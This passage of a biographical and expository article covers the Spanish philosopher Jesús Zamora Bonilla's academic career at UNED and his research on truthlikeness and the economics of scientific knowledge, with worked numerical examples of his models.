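# Jesús Zamora Bonilla: philosopher of science, economist and public writer

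## Training and university career, from 1986 to the present

Jesús Zamora Bonilla (Madrid, 1963) is a Spanish philosopher of science who also trained as an economist. He is professor of logic and philosophy of science at the Universidad Nacional de Educación a Distancia (UNED), Spain's public distance-learning university. Specialists read his work on truthlikeness, the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another, and on the economics of scientific knowledge, which uses economic models of choice, competition and exchange to explain how scientists come to accept claims. His papers have appeared in *Synthese*, *Philosophy of Science*, *Economics & Philosophy* and other leading journals in the field, according to a biographical note from the academic publisher IGI Global. He and Ian Jarvie edited *The SAGE Handbook of Philosophy of Social Science* (2011).

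General readers in Spain are more likely to know him from elsewhere. The publisher's note to Zamora Bonilla's *La nada nadea* (2023), a book in defence of nihilism, mentions blogs, a busy Twitter account, several mystery novels and a television series, *This is philosophy*, that he helped to create for the state broadcaster TVE. His entry in the members' list of the European Network for the Philosophy of the Social Sciences, ENPOSS, adds "atheism activist" to the professorship and the novels. (Javier Zamora Bonilla, who works on the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset at the Universidad Complutense in Madrid, is a different scholar.)

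### Two doctorates and a school post

Zamora Bonilla earned four degrees at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid: a first degree in philosophy in 1986 and a doctorate in 1993, then a first degree in economics in 1995 and a second doctorate in 2001. These dates come from his CV, *Jesús Pedro Zamora Bonilla*, which he wrote while he was dean of his faculty. It is on the website of the Académie Internationale de Philosophie des Sciences (AIPS), of which he is a full member.

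His philosophy thesis was "The verisimilitude of scientific theories", verisimilitude being the older word for truthlikeness. His economics thesis, "Contributions to the economics of scientific knowledge", treated scientists as people who make choices under incentives. He thus continued his work in the philosophy of science during his second doctorate, using methods from economics.

He earned three of the four degrees while working as a schoolteacher. From 1988 to 2002 he taught philosophy and economics in public secondary schools, and in 1994 he also became a *profesor asociado* in the economics department of the Universidad Carlos III in Madrid, on a part-time contract that Spanish universities use for teachers whose main job is elsewhere. There he taught economic methodology, the study of how economists reason and test their claims, starting a year before he had a degree in economics.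 His CV gives 2001 as the end of the Carlos III post and IGI Global gives 2002, which may reflect different ways of counting an academic year.

By the end of this period he already had a place among philosophers of economics. European Forum Alpbach's conference speaker's note, *Jesus Zamora Bonilla*, describes him as academic coordinator of the Urrutia Elejalde Foundation, for which he organised numerous international meetings on economics and philosophy. The note also lists four papers from 2000 to 2003. Two concern truthlikeness and a third concerns scientists' pursuit of fame, so he continued to work on the subject of his first thesis while finishing the second and afterwards.

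### UNED and the chair

In 2002 he gave up both jobs and moved to UNED as *profesor titular*, the permanent rank below full professor. The Spanish government had created the university by decree in August 1972. *Real Decreto 181/2026, de 11 de marzo* (2026), published in the BOE, Spain's official gazette, approves UNED's current statutes and defines the university as a public-law institution with full autonomy in teaching and research. Its students work mostly at a distance, with help from tutors at associated centres around the country. The student members of the philosophy faculty's governing board, listed in UNED's *Junta de Facultad* (2026), belong to centres in Pontevedra, Seville, Palma, Ceuta and half a dozen other places.

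He became *catedrático* in 2008. This is the highest permanent rank in a Spanish public university, and it is filled by competition rather than by seniority alone. The university announces a competition for a chair in a particular field, a commission judges the candidates, and the rector appoints the person it proposes. For example, according to the BOE's *Resolución de 21 de noviembre de 2024* (2024), UNED's rector announced a competition for a chair in moral philosophy on 2 September 2024 and appointed Marta María García Alonso to it less than three months later. That competition followed a university law of 2023, so the rules for Zamora Bonilla's chair may have differed in detail.

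Zamora Bonilla indirectly gives his view of his own route to the university in *In memoriam* (2022), his obituary of Luis Vega Reñón. Vega, born in Astorga in 1943, held UNED's chair of logic and was his colleague for about ten years, until Vega retired. Vega had taught in secondary schools for a decade, nearly always in La Laguna, before he joined UNED in 1979. Zamora Bonilla writes that Vega belonged to a generation for whom moving from school teaching to a university post was still possible and not even very rare. He believes that the near-disappearance of that route in recent decades has deprived Spanish education of "a precious source of vitality", and he adds that Vega thought so too.

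Zamora Bonilla does not mention that he had also moved from school to university teaching, twenty-three years after Vega and after more years as a schoolteacher. Their cases differ somewhat, because by the time he moved he had been teaching part-time at a university since 1994 and held two doctorates. This additional experience and training may have been necessary to make the move in 2002.

In his obituary of Vega, Zamora Bonilla also describes the young department he had joined. UNED's philosophy department had become a faculty only at the end of the 1990s, and the new Department of Logic, History and Philosophy of Science at first included the anthropologists as well. He gives Vega most of the credit for the weight of logic in the philosophy degree, and some for making the faculty a national leader in analytic philosophy. Vega spent the last two decades of his career on a "civil logic"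 that would study how people use arguments on one another as well as the abstract form of those arguments. In Zamora Bonilla's view, Vega came to this project through years of work on what Greek and medieval authors, particularly mathematicians, had counted as a valid argument. That work led him to see logic as an art, or as a kind of social interaction, more than as a formal structure. Zamora Bonilla doesn't claim that this idea influenced him, but the list of his grants suggests that his own research moved in a similar direction while the two were colleagues.

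### Fellowships, societies and funded projects

While at UNED, Zamora Bonilla held visiting fellowships at the Helsinki Collegium for Advanced Studies in 2006, the university at Aix-en-Provence in 2009, the University of Konstanz's Zukunftskolleg in 2012, and the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies in Rome, part of Italy's national research council, in 2015. He later joined the Helsinki Collegium's advisory board.

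He began working for learned societies before he had a full-time university post. In 1999, while still a schoolteacher, he became treasurer of the Spanish Society of Logic, Methodology and Philosophy of Science, and he held the office until 2005 according to his CV, or 2007 according to IGI Global's note. From 2001 to 2007 he was secretary of the Iberian-American Society for Economic Methodology (the Alpbach note lists him as vice-president). He sat on the executive committee of the International Network for Economic Methodology (INEM) from 2006 to 2012, was a founding member of the ENPOSS steering committee, and was associate editor of the *European Journal of Philosophy of Science* from 2009 to 2017. Most of these bodies deal with economics or the social sciences, and only the Spanish society, the journal and AIPS cover the philosophy of science as a whole, so his colleagues abroad seem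 to have known him first as a philosopher of economics.

The CV also records eleven projects that he led with money from the Spanish Ministry of Science. They add up to €268,000.

| Years | Project | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | Psychological Foundations of the Theory of Choice in Economics | €12,000 |
| 2003–2004 | Public Perception of Science and Technology | €18,000 |
| 2005 | Science, Democracy, and Economics | €9,000 |
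| 2005–2006 | Scientific Journalism and Communication | €12,000 |
| 2006–2008 | The Emergence of Techno-Scientific Norms | €11,000 |
| 2006–2007 | Language, Argumentation, and Game Theory | €6,000 |
| 2007–2009 | DivulgaUNED | €64,000 |
| 2008 | INEM meeting | €8,000 |
| 2009–2011 | Towards a New Foundation of the Philosophy of the Social Sciences | €45,000 |
| 2012–2014 | Inferentialism as Social Epistemology | €56,000 |
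| 2015–2018 | Normative Inferences and Interferences in Scientific Activity | €27,000 |

The grant titles suggest that the focus of his work changed, though titles are limited evidence of what a project did. The earliest grants paid for work on economic choice and on how the public sees science. The words "norms" and "argumentation" first appear in 2006, the second still paired with game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. By 2012 economics is gone from the titles. That year's project was named after inferentialism, a view developed by the American philosopher Robert Brandom, on which the meaning of a claim lies in what it commits and entitles a speaker to infer. The last project listed combines inference and norms and applies them to science. In about a decade, his funded work moved from the choices of scientists and consumers to the obligations that people who make claims have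 to one another. He may still have used models of choice in his research after they disappeared from the titles.

The largest single sum went to DivulgaUNED, a project whose name comes from *divulgar*, to popularise. Together with two earlier grants on public perception and journalism, it brought his funding for science communication to €94,000, more than a third of the total. The four projects on norms, argument and inference received €100,000, and the remaining €74,000 went to economics and the social sciences. Popular writing was therefore part of his funded work from the start of his time at UNED, and since 2006 he had also directed the university's master's degree in science communication.

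Truthlikeness, the subject of his first thesis, appears in none of the eleven titles. He had kept publishing on it, as the Alpbach list shows, but this formal work requires few resources, so he may have had little to ask the ministry for.

### Administration and the deanship

He also held an administrative post in most years from 2005. He began with UNED's plan for administrative simplification (2005–2006), became secretary of his department in 2007, and was vice-dean of the Faculty of Philosophy from 2007 to 2009. A year after he got the chair, he became the university's vice-president for economic affairs and planning, serving in 2009 and 2010. His doctorate in economics was a qualification for that job rare among philosophers. He returned to the faculty as vice-dean from 2011 to 2015 and directed its doctoral programme in philosophy from 2013.

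After the faculty elected Zamora Bonilla dean, UNED's rector appointed him with effect from 21 October 2015 (UNED, 2015). He succeeded Jacinto Rivera de Rosales, and had been vice-dean for doctoral studies and research until the day before.

The job covers more than philosophy, since the faculty also teaches social and cultural anthropology. UNED's *Acta de la Junta de Facultad de Filosofía* (2023) records a four-hour board meeting that he chaired in June 2023. He told the board that the new university law set a minimum size for departments, which would mean mergers and leave the faculty with two philosophy departments instead of three. The board's membership list of May 2026 still has directors for all three. He also reported that the faculty had received four of the university's 45 new teaching posts that year. A student asked for the time limit on completing a master's degree to be removed,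 and he answered that the faculty had no power to decide this. When a tutor worried that fewer students had come to tutorials since the pandemic, he replied that the decline had begun before it.

At the same meeting he announced that elections for the board and the deanship would probably take place on 26 October. He left office on 19 November 2023, after a little over eight years as dean, because his term had ended, according to UNED's bulletin (2023). María Asunción Merino Hernando took over the next day. She had been one of his vice-deans since at least December 2020, according to UNED's *Acta de la Junta de Facultad de Filosofía* (2020). The publisher's note to *La nada nadea* introduces him as the current dean, which was still true when it came out in February 2023.

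Since then he has been a professor without a faculty office. In May 2026 he was one of six full professors on the faculty board, which Merino Hernando still chaired as dean. His teaching has changed. The CV from his years as dean lists courses in logic, philosophy of science, philosophy and methodology of the social sciences, sociology of science and science communication. In June 2026 his staff page, UNED's *Jesus Pedro Zamora Bonilla*, instead listed the first part of a general history of science for undergraduates and two master's courses, one on the birth of science in Greece and Rome and the other on the later reception of Greek and Latin science. The change may reflect the department's timetable as much as any new interest of his own. He has also continued to teach outside the degree programmes. In June 2023 the board approved an open course under his direction for the following year,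 "En busca del yo" ("In search of the self").

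## Closeness to the truth: research from the 1993 thesis onward

Zamora Bonilla's first thesis dealt with a problem in Karl Popper's philosophy. Popper held that scientists should try to refute their theories, and he expected most theories to fail sooner or later. Yet he also saw science as a search for truth. Newton's physics turned out to be false. Relativity and quantum mechanics, which replaced it, conflict with each other, so at least one of them is probably false too. If every theory is false, Popper needed some sense in which later theories are closer to the truth than earlier ones.

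People make such judgements easily. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, there are eight planets, so someone who says nine is wrong, but not very wrong. The directory PhilPapers uses the example of Copernicus, who was mistaken in thinking that the planets move in circles but seems closer to the truth than Ptolemy. He also seems closer than someone who says only that planets move in orbits, which is true but tells us very little. Closeness to the truth therefore means closeness to the *whole* truth, and a theory can fall short of that by being wrong or by leaving things out.

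### Popper's definition and its failure

In the early 1960s Popper proposed a definition of closeness to the truth. He treated a theory as a set of statements together with everything that follows logically from them, so a false theory has both true and false consequences. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if every false consequence of A is also a consequence of B, every true consequence of B is also a consequence of A, and either B has a false consequence that A lacks or A has a true consequence that B lacks. If T is the set of all truths and F the set of all falsehoods, then A∩F ⊆ B∩F and B∩T ⊆ A∩T, with at least one inclusion strict.

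In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory under this definition. Zamora Bonilla explains the proof in *Closer to the truth (1)* (2024), the first of his five articles on the subject for the science website Mapping Ignorance. Suppose that A has a true consequence, *a*, that B lacks. Because A is false, it has some false consequence, *f*. So A entails "*a* and *f*", which is false because *f* is. B cannot entail this statement, since it would then entail *a*. A therefore has an extra false consequence as well as an extra true one.

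Now suppose that A avoids one of B's false consequences, *g*. Consider the statement "if *f*, then *g*", where *f* is again a false consequence of A. In classical logic a conditional whose first half is false counts as true, so this one is true. B entails it, because B entails *g*. A does not, because A entails *f* and would then entail *g* as well. A therefore lacks one of B's true consequences as well as the false one.

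For example, let B be the theory that there are nine planets, and let A add that Jupiter is the largest. A looks like an improvement, but it also implies that there are nine planets *and* Jupiter is the largest, which is a falsehood that B does not imply.

Popper responded that his view of science needed only an intuitive idea of closeness to the truth, with no precise definition. In *Closer to the truth (2)* (Mapping Ignorance, 2025), Zamora Bonilla calls this response disappointing. Scientific realists believe that successful theories are at least approximately true, and he thinks their position is in danger if nobody can say what "approximately" means.

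### The trouble with similarity

Most philosophers who wanted a precise definition took one of two approaches. Some kept Popper's comparison but restricted the consequences that count, for instance to a theory's axioms. Others, led by Ilkka Niiniluoto and Graham Oddie, used possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be in a given language. They treated a theory as the set of worlds in which it would be true, and considered it close to the truth if those worlds resemble the actual one.

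Oddie used the average resemblance. Niiniluoto thought averaging overrated cautious theories that are true in very many worlds. He combined the distance of a theory's nearest world with the sum of the distances of all its worlds, so that a theory scores lower if it leaves many remote possibilities open.

Both men needed a way to say how much one world resembles another, and they met a problem that Mapping Ignorance explains through the "ugly duckling theorem". In an example with three days, the first is hot and wet, the second hot and dry, and the third cold and dry. The second day seems more like the first than the third does, because the first two are both hot. But a language could have no word for "hot" and instead have a word, R, for days that are either hot and wet or cold and dry. In this language the first day is R and wet, the second is not-R and dry, and the third is R and dry. The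 first and third days therefore share a property, while the first and second share none. There is no logical reason to prefer either vocabulary, so any ranking by similarity depends on which properties one chooses to treat as basic.

### A measure of how close a theory looks

Zamora Bonilla accepted this conclusion and built on it. "Veri-simil-itude is essentially a question of seeming", he writes in *Closer to the truth (3)*, published in Mapping Ignorance. He set out to measure how close to the truth a theory looks to a particular scientist with particular evidence. He first published this approach in *Synthese* in 1992, calling it "truthlikeness without truth".

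He starts with the scientist's degrees of belief, treated as probabilities. The similarity of two propositions is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that at least one is. It equals 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are incompatible. Let H be a hypothesis, E the accepted evidence and T the whole truth. The closeness of H to the truth, as the scientist sees it, is the similarity of H to E multiplied by the similarity of E to T. Since E is true, T is one of the possibilities that E leaves open, and the similarity of E to T comes to p(T)/p(E). The term p(T) is the same for every theory, so he drops it:

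Vs(H,E) = [p(H and E) / p(H or E)] × [1 / p(E)] = p(H given E) / p(H or E)

In *Empirical Success, Closeness to Evidence, and Approximation to the Truth*, Cevolani and Tambolo (2023) give the same formula from a 1996 paper by Zamora Bonilla and call 1/p(E) the "rigor" of the evidence. The more surprising the evidence was beforehand, the more informative it is.

The formula contains only the probabilities of whole propositions, so two people with the same beliefs will get the same result even if one of them describes the weather with R in place of "hot". The arbitrary element now lies in the beliefs, which may differ from one scientist to another.

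Suppose that the evidence had a probability of 0.2 before anyone collected it, and compare four theories.

| Theory | Relation to the evidence | Prior probability | p(H given E) / p(H or E) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | E entails A | 0.4 | 1 / 0.4 | 2.5 |
| B | E entails B | 0.8 | 1 / 0.8 | 1.25 |
| C | C entails E | 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.2 | 2.5 |
| D | D entails E | 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.2 | 1.25 |

The evidence has established both A and B, so neither carries any risk of being false. A scores higher because it rules out more, which also made it the less probable of the two beforehand. C and D both go beyond the evidence and explain all of it, but either could still be wrong. Here C scores higher because it is more probable and D explains the known data no better. Scientists who judged theories by probability alone would never go beyond the data, while those who judged by content alone would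 favour the most speculative theory. On this measure, they prefer the claim with more content when the evidence has established both, and the more plausible theory when both explain all the evidence.

A tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", always scores 1, which also sets a minimum standard for theories. In *Closer to the truth (4)*, published in Mapping Ignorance, Zamora Bonilla shows that a theory that explains the evidence beats a tautology only if its prior probability is greater than p(E) squared, which is 0.04 in the example. A theory with a prior of 0.03 would score 0.75, less than the tautology, even though it explained every observation. He admits that this sounds unlike Popper, who always recommended bold theories. But he thinks a realist should accept the limit, because too much speculation can lead scientists away from the region where the truth may lie.

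The highest possible score is 1/p(E), or 5 in the example, and only a theory equivalent to the evidence can reach it, as he notes in Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (5)* (2025). A bare summary of the data therefore scores higher than any theory that explains them, which seems odd for a measure of what scientists value, but this lasts only until new evidence arrives. Suppose C predicts a further result, an experiment confirms it, and the old and new evidence together had a prior probability of 0.125. C's score rises to 6.4, while the summary of the old data still scores 5. Zamora Bonilla proves that a successful prediction never lowers a theory's score, even when the theory had only made the result more likely. He also shows that a new theory gains if someone derives an older, successful theory from it, because it takes over the older theory's successes.

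### From the measure to scientific method

His first book, *Mentiras a medias* ("Half-lies", 1996), studies the whole verisimilitude programme, including his own proposal. It seems to have had few readers at first. David Teira, who later wrote with him on the economist Milton Friedman, reviewed it in the journal *Theoria* in 2000. In the review's opening lines, which are on his PhilPeople profile, Teira calls the book a wide-ranging study, says that philosophers had already discussed its original proposal internationally, and blames only the distributor for many readers not yet knowing of it.

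Part of that discussion concerned whether a theory of verisimilitude could bear on scientific method. One critic thought it unrealistic to offer tools to working scientists and wanted philosophers in the field to settle for clarifying the concept. Zamora Bonilla replied in 2000 that this would defeat the purpose of the concept, which Popper had introduced to show that science is a rational pursuit of truth. He argued that defenders of verisimilitude therefore have to show that scientists' rules can, at least in principle, be understood as ways of getting closer to the truth.

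He had already tried this for economics. In *Verisimilitude and the scientific strategy of economic theory* (1999), he treated scientists as maximising "empirical verisimilitude", his name for the measure, and explained some of the differences between physics and economics by how hard each strategy is to pursue in the two fields. He used the same idea to revisit an old dispute among economists over whether it matters that their models rest on unrealistic assumptions.

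A 2002 paper, which UNED lists as "Verisimilitude and the dynamics of scientific research programmes", extended the approach to the ideas of Imre Lakatos, a follower of Popper. Lakatos thought that scientists work within research programmes, combining a stock of hypotheses into successive theories according to a plan, so a programme can survive the failure of one theory. In Zamora Bonilla's reconstruction, the score of theories that explain the data depends on their prior probability, which suggests that scientists should begin with the combinations of hypotheses that fit together best. He sums this up in Mapping Ignorance as "try first the most likely".

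That rule suits a mature field better than a young one. Early on, researchers expect the evidence to change a lot, and he thinks they will judge a theory by its *expected* score, averaged over all the complete descriptions of the world that the evidence still allows. This average equals p(E given H)/p(E). When the evidence is the same for every theory, it ranks them only by how probable each makes the data, regardless of prior plausibility. In the example, C and D now tie at 5, although C was twice as plausible as D. Researchers in a young field can therefore reasonably pursue crude models or very speculative ideas, as long as these fit the data.

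Once the evidence has settled, plausibility counts again, and scientists begin to argue more philosophically about which assumptions are believable. In his terms, they are closer to instrumentalists in the short run, caring only about empirical success, and closer to realists in the long run. This is an attractive explanation of why scientists can seem to hold both attitudes, but it depends on his assumption about how they expect evidence to grow. Testing that assumption would require historical cases.

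In *Why are good theories good?* (2013), Zamora Bonilla argued that a high score doesn't settle whether scientists should accept a theory, because acceptance always involves practical criteria as well. He also distinguished being allowed to accept a theory from being obliged to. In *Scientific Inference and the Pursuit of Fame* (2002), he had already proposed that scientists' wish for recognition determines how good a theory must be before they have to accept it.

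### Apparent success and real closeness

Cevolani and Tambolo, who write as realists, object that his formula measures a theory's closeness to the *evidence* rather than to the truth, and that an anti-realist could use it without believing that science gets any nearer to the truth. They point out that if the evidence consists of one statement and a theory merely repeats it, the theory is perfectly successful but leaves out almost everything there is to know.

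Zamora Bonilla's measure has a partial defence against that example. The theory would get the maximum score, but the maximum would be low because such thin evidence has little rigour. The measure has no similar defence against a theory that fits rich evidence but is badly wrong about everything else.

Zamora Bonilla gave up the idea of an objective distance from the truth. In Mapping Ignorance, he looks for objectivity in agreement between scientists instead. Two researchers may disagree about which of two theories looks closer to the truth and still agree that a new experiment has helped one of them. His result on successful predictions supports this, since it holds whatever the researchers' prior beliefs. He presents his definition of closeness to the truth as a simplified model of how scientists judge theories, and he expects it to be only roughly right, like scientists' own models.

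Realists can answer that scientists want to know how close a theory is to the truth, and that how close it looks is only a clue. Niiniluoto's *expected truthlikeness* is an attempt to estimate the actual closeness from that clue. It is the sum, over all possible worlds, of the theory's similarity to each world multiplied by that world's probability given the evidence. Cevolani and Tambolo explain that the estimate becomes more reliable as evidence accumulates, and that it would equal the theory's actual truthlikeness if the evidence ruled out all possible worlds but one.

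Niiniluoto, however, needs a measure of similarity between worlds, so he faces the problem of the three days again. Zamora Bonilla adds that nobody has calibrated such estimates for real theories or proved useful rules of method from them. His criticism about the rules is sound, and his own approach does better there. But his approach is hardly easier to calibrate, since nobody knows what prior probability to give general relativity either.

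Refuted theories are a more serious problem for him. If the evidence contradicts a theory, p(H given E) is zero and so is the score. Newton's mechanics then scores the same as the flat-earth theory, although Popper had wanted a definition in order to rank false theories. Cevolani and Tambolo acknowledge that Zamora Bonilla discussed this limitation in 1996. They propose a simpler measure that avoids it, which subtracts the number of observations a theory gets wrong from the number it gets right and divides the result by the total number of observations. A theory that is right about seven observations out of ten, wrong about two and silent on one scores 0.5, and one that is right about three and wrong about six scores –0.3.

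His own solution is to judge a refuted theory against a looser version of the evidence. Precise measurements of the planets contradict Kepler's laws, for example, but the laws perfectly explain a close approximation to those measurements. This can restore a ranking among refuted theories. Suppose one such theory fits the evidence within a narrow margin of error, and the evidence loosened by that margin has a prior probability of 0.25. A cruder theory fits only a very loose version, with a probability of 0.5. If both theories have a prior of 0.1, they score 1.6 and 0.4. The repair works in simple cases, but someone has to decide which approximations count, because the formula doesn't specify them.

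### Later views on realism

In 1992 Zamora Bonilla concluded that a rational and even "realist" account of science could do without truth in the ordinary sense, in which a statement is true if things are as it describes them. The later derivation shows how this is possible, because the whole truth appears in it only as a constant that cancels out of every comparison. He has still kept the word realism. In Mapping Ignorance he recommends being a "realistic realist", someone who aims at the whole truth but is wary of straying too far from the evidence to reach it.

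He returned to the dispute in *Realism versus anti-realism* (2019), subtitled "philosophical problem or scientific concern?" The article appeared in a special issue of *Synthese* on unconceived alternatives, the argument that scientists have repeatedly failed to imagine the theories that later replaced their own and are probably failing to do so now. His earlier work on research programmes had modelled scientists as becoming more realist as their evidence settles, which gave him a reason to treat realism as partly their own concern.

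The research portal of Consorcio Madroño, a library consortium of Madrid universities, lists his latest paper on the subject, "Hasok Chang's Pragmatic Realism: A Deflationary View", under 2026 in *Foundations of Science*. In *Realism for Realistic People* (2022), Chang defines a proposition as true to the extent that people can rely on it in "operationally coherent" activities, roughly those whose parts work together to achieve their aim. Philosophers usually call an account deflationary when it gives a notion less weight than others do, so the title suggests a more modest reading of Chang's realism than Chang's own.

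Chang and Zamora Bonilla both work with matters of degree and start from what inquirers can do or know. But Chang redefines truth, whereas Zamora Bonilla leaves the concept unchanged and measures only how close to the truth a theory appears to be. Chang can therefore say that systems of practice with no common measure each contain true propositions. Two incompatible theories can both score well on Zamora Bonilla's measure, but at most one of them can be true.

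## Science as an economy: research from the 2001 thesis onward

Scientists want their colleagues to recognise their work. From the late 1970s, sociologists who studied laboratories described researchers negotiating over what would count as a result, and some concluded that accepted theories reflect struggles for power more than the laws of nature. Zamora Bonilla accepts much of this description, but he asks whether the conclusion follows and why anyone should trust what scientists agree on if they are seeking recognition.

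His answer comes from an old idea in economics, that self-interested people can produce good results for everyone under the right rules. He outlined the programme in *Cuestiones de sociología y economía de la ciencia* (1998), a working paper for the Universidad Carlos III. He proposed that scientists are rational agents and that the main features of science are an equilibrium of their decisions, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

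The 2001 thesis grew into a textbook, *La lonja del saber* (2003). The title means roughly "the knowledge exchange", since a *lonja* is a wholesale market. Teira Serrano (2006) describes the book's two halves in a critical notice, *Por una filosofía social de la ciencia*. The first covers the rules of science, including the incentives to report experiments truthfully and the way journals select papers. The second covers how a community comes to accept a theory. UNED also published an electronic edition (2022).

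### Rules that rivals could agree on

Zamora Bonilla's argument about rules appeared in 2002 in *Scientific Inference and the Pursuit of Fame*, which defines recognition as the number of colleagues who explicitly accept a scientist's theory as correct. If scientists want only recognition and have no rules, nobody will accept a rival's theory, because evidence is never complete and anyone can say that the theory needs more testing. But then nobody can win recognition, and a person who wanted it would have no reason to become a scientist.

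Researchers can therefore gain from an exchange in which each agrees to accept a rival's theory once it has passed certain tests, if the others do the same. Zamora Bonilla calls this a contractarian approach, and he borrows from constitutional economics, which studies how people choose the rules they will live under. Researchers choose their rules "under a veil of ignorance", in John Rawls's phrase. A rule of method will apply for years to problems nobody has thought of yet, so a researcher can't easily tell whose theories it will favour and has reason to want a rule that gives everyone a fair chance. Luetge, in *Saving Science from Science Studies*, defends a similar use of constitutional economics, with consensus as the normative basis.

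The next step is to show that they will choose demanding rules. Suppose that five equally able researchers are working on a problem, and that a theory wins only if no other theory passes the agreed threshold. If the threshold is so low that each researcher has a 50% chance of passing, each has only a 3% chance of being the sole winner, because rivals will usually pass too. If it is so high that each has a 5% chance of passing, each has a 4% chance of winning. The best threshold gives each a 20% chance of passing and an 8% chance of winning. In general, with *n* researchers, the best threshold gives each a 1/*n* chance of passing, so on average one theory per problem will be acceptable.

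This result depends on an odd rule, though, under which no theory wins if more than one passes the threshold. Zamora Bonilla compares it with a rule under which the best theory wins if it passes the threshold. Every researcher does at least as well under this second rule, so the community would reject the first. But researchers who care only about recognition would then want no threshold at all. One of the five would always win, so each would have a 20% chance, compared with 8% under the first rule. They would have to accept the best theory on offer, however bad it was.

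He also considers a third rule, under which scientists may choose freely among the theories that pass, but it does little to help. By his formula, if there are five researchers who care only about fame, they will again prefer no threshold if having one of several acceptable theories is worth at least a tenth as much as winning alone.

Fame alone therefore doesn't guarantee high standards in this model. Zamora Bonilla notes that scientists sometimes reject every proposed solution as too poor, and he infers that they either care about knowledge as well or have chosen a rule other than "the best theory wins". If they value a win more when the threshold is higher, they will want a threshold even under the "best theory wins" rule. That extra value could come from a love of knowledge or, he points out, from fame, because people admire the winner of a hard contest more.

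Even a modest extra value for passing a harder test can be enough to make researchers prefer a strict standard. Suppose that the quality of theories is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a win is worth 1 plus the threshold. Under "the best theory wins", the best threshold is 0.33 with two researchers, 0.59 with five and 0.83 with twenty. When many people are competing, somebody will almost certainly pass a hard test, so raising the standard barely lowers each researcher's chance of winning. The argument seems most convincing in this form, in which competition turns a mild preference for difficulty into a strict standard.

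Later work stated the conclusion more strongly. In *An Economic Model of Scientific Rules* (2006), Ferreira and Zamora-Bonilla argue that scientists who seek recognition will favour norms that tend to select theories of high value as knowledge, and will favour still stricter norms if they also care about that value. In *Objetividad y racionalidad en la economía del conocimiento científico* (2018), Zamora Bonilla adds that competing scientists will probably set a higher standard than each would choose working alone. He suggests that this standard may be too high for the public, who might prefer to have more problems solved slightly less well.

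### How ignorant are the scientists?

The veil of ignorance is more plausible for very general rules, such as the rule that theories must be consistent with the data, than for the rules of a particular field. Zamora Bonilla himself gives the example of a researcher who is good at stating theories as axioms and would therefore vote for a rule that favours axiomatic theories. A specialist in large experiments could likewise guess who would gain from a rule requiring large samples.

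He also drops the assumption that everyone wants the same threshold. Of two imagined researchers, Strict and Lenient, Strict may want a higher threshold because he cares more about knowledge, or because he expects to produce better theories. The second reason assumes he knows something about his own prospects, which a full veil of ignorance would hide. Suppose that Strict would like theories to pass 80 tests out of 100 but would accept 60, while Lenient would like 50 but would accept 70. They can agree on anything from 60 to 70. If both could easily find good jobs elsewhere, each would concede less and there might be no agreement. Some researchers might also vote for a higher threshold than they want, to deter competitors. Zamora Bonilla observes that this "collusive" behaviour would at least raise the quality of accepted theories.

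Even a rule that everyone wants in advance can be inconvenient later, when a rival's theory passes the test. The community then needs members who punish rule-breakers, and it must also punish members who fail to do so. Zamora Bonilla concedes in a footnote that these second-level rules are even harder to explain by self-interest than ordinary ones. On his account, a norm is binding because scientists treat it as a commitment. If a researcher appeals to a rule when it helps her theory, her colleagues take this as a promise to follow it when it doesn't. He says historical case studies would be needed to show whether scientists regularly behave this way.

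People outside science are not party to the contract. Teira Serrano reports a related objection from the philosopher Fernando Broncano, who thinks that an agreement among scientists cannot explain why the society that pays for research should accept their values. Broncano wants to add some genuine concern for truth. That may not be enough to secure trust. Bright (2016) argues in *On fraud* that scientists who sincerely want the truth to spread may commit more fraud. This is a reason to look at rules as well as motives, as Zamora Bonilla does. But Broncano has a point, because a contract that suits scientists may suit the public less well.

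### How a community can stay with the worse theory

Rules of method often leave room for choice, and scientists may then look at what their colleagues are doing. In *The Elementary Economics of Scientific Consensus* (1999), Zamora Bonilla assumes that a scientist's decision to accept a claim depends on her private information about its value and on the proportion of colleagues who accept it.

Suppose theory A is worth 5 to every scientist and theory B is worth 4. A scientist who accepts either theory also gains 3 times the share of colleagues who accept it. If everyone accepts A, each scientist gets 8, and one who switched to B would get only 4. If everyone accepts B, each gets 7, and one who switched to A would get 5. Both situations are stable, although everyone knows that A is better and would be better off if all accepted it.

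The outcome depends on how many scientists accept each theory at the start. A is more attractive if more than a third of scientists already accept it, and B is more attractive if fewer do. Two communities with the same evidence could therefore settle on different theories if the evidence reached them in a different order.

Now suppose that everyone accepts B and new experiments slowly raise the value of A. Nobody switches when it reaches 5.5, 6 or 6.5. Once it passes 7, a scientist does better by switching even if nobody else does, and each switch makes A more attractive to the rest. The whole community may then switch to A after one unremarkable experiment. Zamora Bonilla uses this to explain how very small changes in the evidence could cause scientific revolutions.

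Several people built models of this kind. Zamora Bonilla's survey of them, *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (and 6)* (Mapping Ignorance, 2014), begins with Cristina Bicchieri, who in 1988 treated rules of method as conventions. On her account, scientists follow a rule because they expect others to, and a different rule would have served them equally well. He objects that scientists may prefer one rule to another. In his own models they also differ in how they judge a theory, so a stable outcome need not be unanimous. In the 2018 article, he gives the example of a hypothesis whose acceptance could settle at 20% or 70%, but at no other level. He accepts that this allows a limited relativism, since the same evidence and social relations could have led to a different consensus. But as the evidence for a hypothesis improves, the possible levels of acceptance rise, and eventually only one very high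 level tends to remain.

Scientists can escape a bad consensus through better evidence or by moving together. In the illustration, nobody gains by switching from B to A alone, but if everyone switches at once, each one's payoff rises from 7 to 8. If a group with more than two-thirds of the community switches, its members gain immediately. A group of just over a third can also succeed if its members accept a temporary loss while others follow. Mapping Ignorance gives the general result that when there are two stable outcomes and one is better for everybody, no coalition can move the community away from the better one.

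Zamora Bonilla concludes that science may owe its efficiency less to an invisible hand or a central planner than to researchers' freedom to form groups. The idea is appealing and fits the way new schools and specialist journals start. But the result requires everyone to gain from the change. Scientists who have spent twenty years developing B may not gain, and would then oppose the coalition.

### Argument as a game

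In the consensus model, a scientist accepts or rejects a claim, and a number represents how much she likes it. The model leaves out arguments, even though researchers spend much of their time giving reasons, and a good reason can oblige a colleague to accept something she would rather not.

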